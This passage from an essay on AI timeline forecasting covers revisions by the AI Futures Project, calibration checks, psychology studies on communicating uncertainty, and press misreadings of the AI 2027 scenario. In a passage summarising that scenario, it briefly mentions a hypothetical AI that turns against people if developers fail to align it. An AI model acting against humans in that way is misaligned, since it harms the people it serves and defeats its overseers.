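Some of the panel's answers are easy to misread as probabilities. One question asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. They changed this after criticism, and *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, now has the corrected wording. The two readings are very different, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid"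 is also sure that most of the panel won't.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more often and more publicly than almost anyone. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for expert-level AI from 2028 to the end of 2030. Observer (2026) reported that in February the group judged progress to be about two thirds as fast as in the scenario and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. The group then began moving its dates earlier again. The table shows the medians for automated coding.

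| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Pace of events compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its measure of time horizons, and three new models had fit the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Some researchers at AI companies also kept saying that automated research was close, which the group counted as weak evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues went further and forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than automated coding, for 2027.

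A single percentage for the pace of events leaves out a lot of variation. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. In November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, though most of its earlier comparisons had found events behind.

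Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they know they will name an earlier date next year, they should name it now. The group's move to later dates and back therefore isn't necessarily a fault, though newspapers treated the first move as a retreat and readers might reasonably see the second as a sign that the group doesn't know what it thinks. The AI researchers' surveys look worse by this standard. Their median has moved earlier every time, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042, even though each year that passes without human-level AI rules out some early dates and should, by itself, push the median later. The field as a whole seems to have been slow to learn, though individual researchers may not have been, since each survey had different respondents.

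We can also check whether the revisions were too large by adding up their squares. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts with a probability *p*, the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). This is also the forecaster's expected Brier penalty at the start, which each revision reduces on average. Someone who keeps overreacting to the news will tend to exceed this total.

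Kokotajlo's probability that AI matching top experts will arrive by January 2029 was about 50% in April 2025 and 28% in early 2026. His medians suggest perhaps 45% in April 2026, and we might guess 70% for November. The squared changes are 0.048, 0.029 and 0.063, which add up to 0.14, compared with an expected total of 0.25. If the AI arrives on time and he makes no more revisions, the last step from 70% to 100% will bring the total to 0.23, close to the expected total. If it doesn't arrive, the step from 70% to zero will bring the total to 0.63, and the November revision will look like an overreaction. One question can't settle whether he overreacts in general, and this one can't even suggest an answer before 2029.

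There is a stronger case that the group was overconfident in August, when November's 1.7-fold speed-up had less than a 4% chance even under its most aggressive model. A forecaster should expect one such surprise in 25 unrelated forecasts, but this was one of the most important quantities in the model, and the forecast covered less than three months.

The outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from METR's judgement rather than a direct measurement. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that rise, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.23, and the August forecast might have been accurate. But Lifland and colleagues accepted the higher figure and looked for the fault in their model. If they were right to accept it, they were also right to change their dates, and their mistake was being so sure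 about the autumn.

### From benchmarks to arrival dates

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too optimistic. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which an expert scores 1 (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13). They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and too pessimistic about tests of hacking and computer use.

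They did worse outside the benchmarks. Although they were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters who expected transformative AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, even though their forecasts differed somewhat. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Epoch AI explains that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think transformative AI will take a long time to arrive. Ege Erdil, for example, disagrees with Lifland largely about what the scores mean. If both would have predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a score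 of 40.7% gives us no reason to prefer either view.

The benchmark record counts against one kind of argument for late arrival. Anyone who expected transformative AI in the 2050s because they thought AI wouldn't do original mathematics before then needs an earlier date or a different reason. The record doesn't affect arguments like Arvind Narayanan's, which depend on how slowly organisations change. Fast revenue growth is slight evidence against his view, since it shows that firms are buying the technology quickly. But firms also bought electric motors before they knew how to arrange a factory around them.

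The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term judgement to trust. It compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. However, 38 questions is a small sample, and the long-term forecasts were about catastrophes rather than when transformative AI will arrive.

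A few long-range forecasts about world politics are old enough to check. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and three co-authors scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where expertise gave no advantage at short range. Long-range probabilities can therefore contain some information, at least about things that change slowly. Nuclear programmes take decades and leave traces, and there are few countries that might start one, whereas AI capabilities have been changing several times a year.

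The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should then favour the experts 90–10. If he doesn't, the reader should favour the superforecasters about 52–48.

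## How audiences respond to numbers, words and dates

Forecasters whose estimates span a wide range of years may still give the public a single year because they expect people to distrust anything less definite. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine similarly wrote in a 2017 report on science communication that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Psychologists have since tested this idea on more than 40,000 people and found that the reaction depends on how a speaker expresses the uncertainty.

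### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, gave a numerical probability, or said one outcome was "more likely" than another. Given a choice, they were more likely to pick an adviser whose advice was uncertain than one who claimed certainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions an exception, that people disliked hearing a confident adviser add "probably".

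A forecaster can therefore express uncertainty with confidence. Audiences would probably respond better to "There's a 50% chance by 2038" than to "I'm not sure, maybe 2038", although both allow for many other dates.

People can like advice without following it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 more studies, with 17,615 participants and money at stake. In some, people predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction, for example 45. Half saw only that number. The others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

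In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The result was the same whether the range covered 75% or 95% of the probability, and whether or not people knew how well the adviser had done before. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable.

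These were good conditions for giving a range, because the games took place within days and 30 to 60 points is easy to picture. But Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years, and a reader might well conclude that he has nothing useful to tell them.

### Ranges and general warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ranges with general warnings of uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a minimum and maximum, while others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

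Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on trust in its producers. The general warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its producers by 0.21. The team then tried a range in a real BBC News story about unemployment. The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey noticed the extra uncertainty, but it didn't measurably reduce their trust.

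People may react differently to predictions than to figures about the present, such as unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range didn't lower trust in the forecast or in the people who made it, but a general warning lowered trust in the number.

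The top of that range is about three times the bottom, while the top of Ord's is 33 times the bottom, so the experiment offers only limited reassurance about AI timelines. In another experiment, cited by Kerr and colleagues, a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and made them trust the information less.

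Most of these experiments measured trust rather than understanding. Forecasters who avoid numbers have to use words, and people understand the same words differently. The IPCC's climate reports use "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%, but the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers tended to place both phrases much closer to 50%. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

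Words also cause problems when readers combine several experts' forecasts. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky, 2019) found that people average numerical forecasts but treat verbal ones as if they add up. If two experts each give an event a 60% chance, most readers will settle near 60%, but if both call it "likely", readers may become more confident than either expert. AI forecasters draw on much of the same evidence, so a reader who hears five of them say "soon" could easily end up too sure.

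People struggle with very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, rewording a question changed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). This is a good reason to be careful with polls about extinction, but most disputed probabilities about AI dates lie between 10% and 90%, where people have more practice.

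### Experiments on AI forecasts

The experiment closest to the question of AI timelines tested dates without probabilities. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 US adults that experts expected transformative AI to put people out of work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

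Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but when Menon and Zhang looked at each date separately, only 2060 had a significant effect on worry about job loss. They suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable (*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, UC Merced, 2025). That fits a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the public expected slower progress than specialists did. The median forecast for when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

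If the groups in Menon and Zhang's experiment were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations most of the time, so a large effect of the date would have shown up. But people had seen much less of AI in early 2024, and reading a single paragraph is a weak substitute for months of news. The result counts against naming an early year just to get the public's attention. It doesn't show whether "30% by 2030" would work better.

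A longer presentation can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of people at a talk and two-sided conversation about the risk. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the question was about risk rather than dates. Still, members of the public gave probabilities and revised them after hearing arguments.

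### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team began its first draft in January 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, his median had moved to 2028 by publication, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. So both thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

Readers could learn from Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that other members of the team expected slower progress. But the scenario's summary, as reposted by a forum user called Manuel, began with "We predict" and described the story as "our best guess". The prediction was only that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact over the next decade, but a reader who saw those words under the title AI 2027 could reasonably take the year as a prediction too.

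In January 2026, after the group published a new model with later dates, newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". That was partly fair, since his median had moved later. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine *Inc.*, went much further and opened with the claim that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027.

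He had made no such prediction, even as fiction. *Inc.* had presented a possible event in 2030 as a forecast for 2027. In Alexander's summary of the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. It could turn against people as early as 2030, but only if its developers have failed to align it with human values.

The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication it thought had made mistakes. Only one replied, and it denied making any. The group also accepted that the confusion was understandable, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default instead of one based on Lifland's inputs.

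The year had more influence than the corrections. In April 2026, Observer correctly reported that the scenario had called AGI by 2027 "plausible", then referred in the next paragraph to "that prophesied AGI moment". Ord had warned in his essay for Forethought that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", rather than as a median, as academics may hope.

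None of this shows that the public can't use probabilities, because most people who heard about *AI 2027* probably never saw a probability. The title may also have helped draw the almost one million people who visited the website within weeks, and a table of percentages would surely have drawn fewer.

### The headline of November 2026

The group's next big revision had a bolder title than the first. Lifland and colleagues called their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its first few paragraphs are more careful:

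| | Headline | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "The intelligence explosion" | Two defined levels of AI |
| Automated researchers better than the best human team | Not mentioned | "Likely" in 2027 |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | Not mentioned | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Condition | None | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Possible errors | "Looks like" | The modelling may contain mistakes |

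The headline is defensible if the explosion begins when automated researchers arrive, since all the forecasters thought that would probably happen in 2027. But many readers will assume that "intelligence explosion" means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and at least one forecaster thought there was about a 65% chance that such AI would not arrive before 2028. "After all" also suggests that the group had been right about 2027 from the start. Ten months earlier, the group had complained about newspapers that implied it had ever been confident in that year.

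A headline of about the same length would have matched the forecast: "Automated AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down." The group was calling for an urgent pause in AI development and may have thought a strong headline was the best way to get attention.

### Incentives to sound certain

Gaertig and Simmons review evidence that people prefer advisers who give precise estimates and assume that confident speakers know more. When people can't easily check who was right, they prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones. This applies to forecasts of transformative AI, which nobody can check for years. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) found that people believe a claim more readily when the speaker leaves themselves out of it. Forecasters may therefore gain credibility by hiding that they are giving an opinion.

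Company leaders have further reasons to name early dates. In January 2026, Dario Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months from AI that could handle most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. He may well have believed it, but such a claim can also attract investors, customers and staff immediately. If the claim proves wrong, any embarrassment comes later, and only if people remember the date and agree on what "most" meant.

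Vagueness protects forecasters because nobody can show that a claim like "AI may arrive sooner than people think" was wrong. Someone who says "30% by 2030" risks a bad score and still gets less attention than someone who announces a year. Audiences could change this by asking forecasters what probabilities they gave in the past and how those forecasts turned out. Gaertig and Simmons's review suggests that overconfidence helps forecasters most when nobody asks for this record.

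### A statement for a lay reader

The following example restates Ord's forecast from early 2026 in plain language. The forecast predates METR's report on Anthropic, so the wording matters more here than the figures.

> Transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by early 2031 (about a 20% chance), but has an even chance (50%) of arriving by 2038. There is about a 10% chance that it will take more than a century or never arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. The dates are far apart because well-informed experts still disagree by decades.

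Budescu's research supports putting "20%" next to "unlikely", since readers interpret the word alone in very different ways. The experiments on trust also support giving percentages, because people reacted worse to general warnings than to numbers.

The 2038 date gives readers a central estimate. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range lowered trust in a number when the range appeared alone, but not when it came with a best estimate. Gaertig and Simmons always gave a best guess with the range, too.

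Giving two dates in the opening sentence makes it harder for a journalist to reduce the forecast to one year. Tom Adamczewski, in a passage Grilo quotes, recommends this approach for the survey of AI researchers. The history of *AI 2027* supports his advice, though nobody has tested it in an experiment.

The definition is included because forecasts for different kinds of AI can be decades apart, and because *Inc.* confused the arrival of superintelligence with the end of the world. The explanation for the wide range has the least evidence. People trust a number less when they read only that it is uncertain, but none of these experiments tested whether explaining the uncertainty helps.
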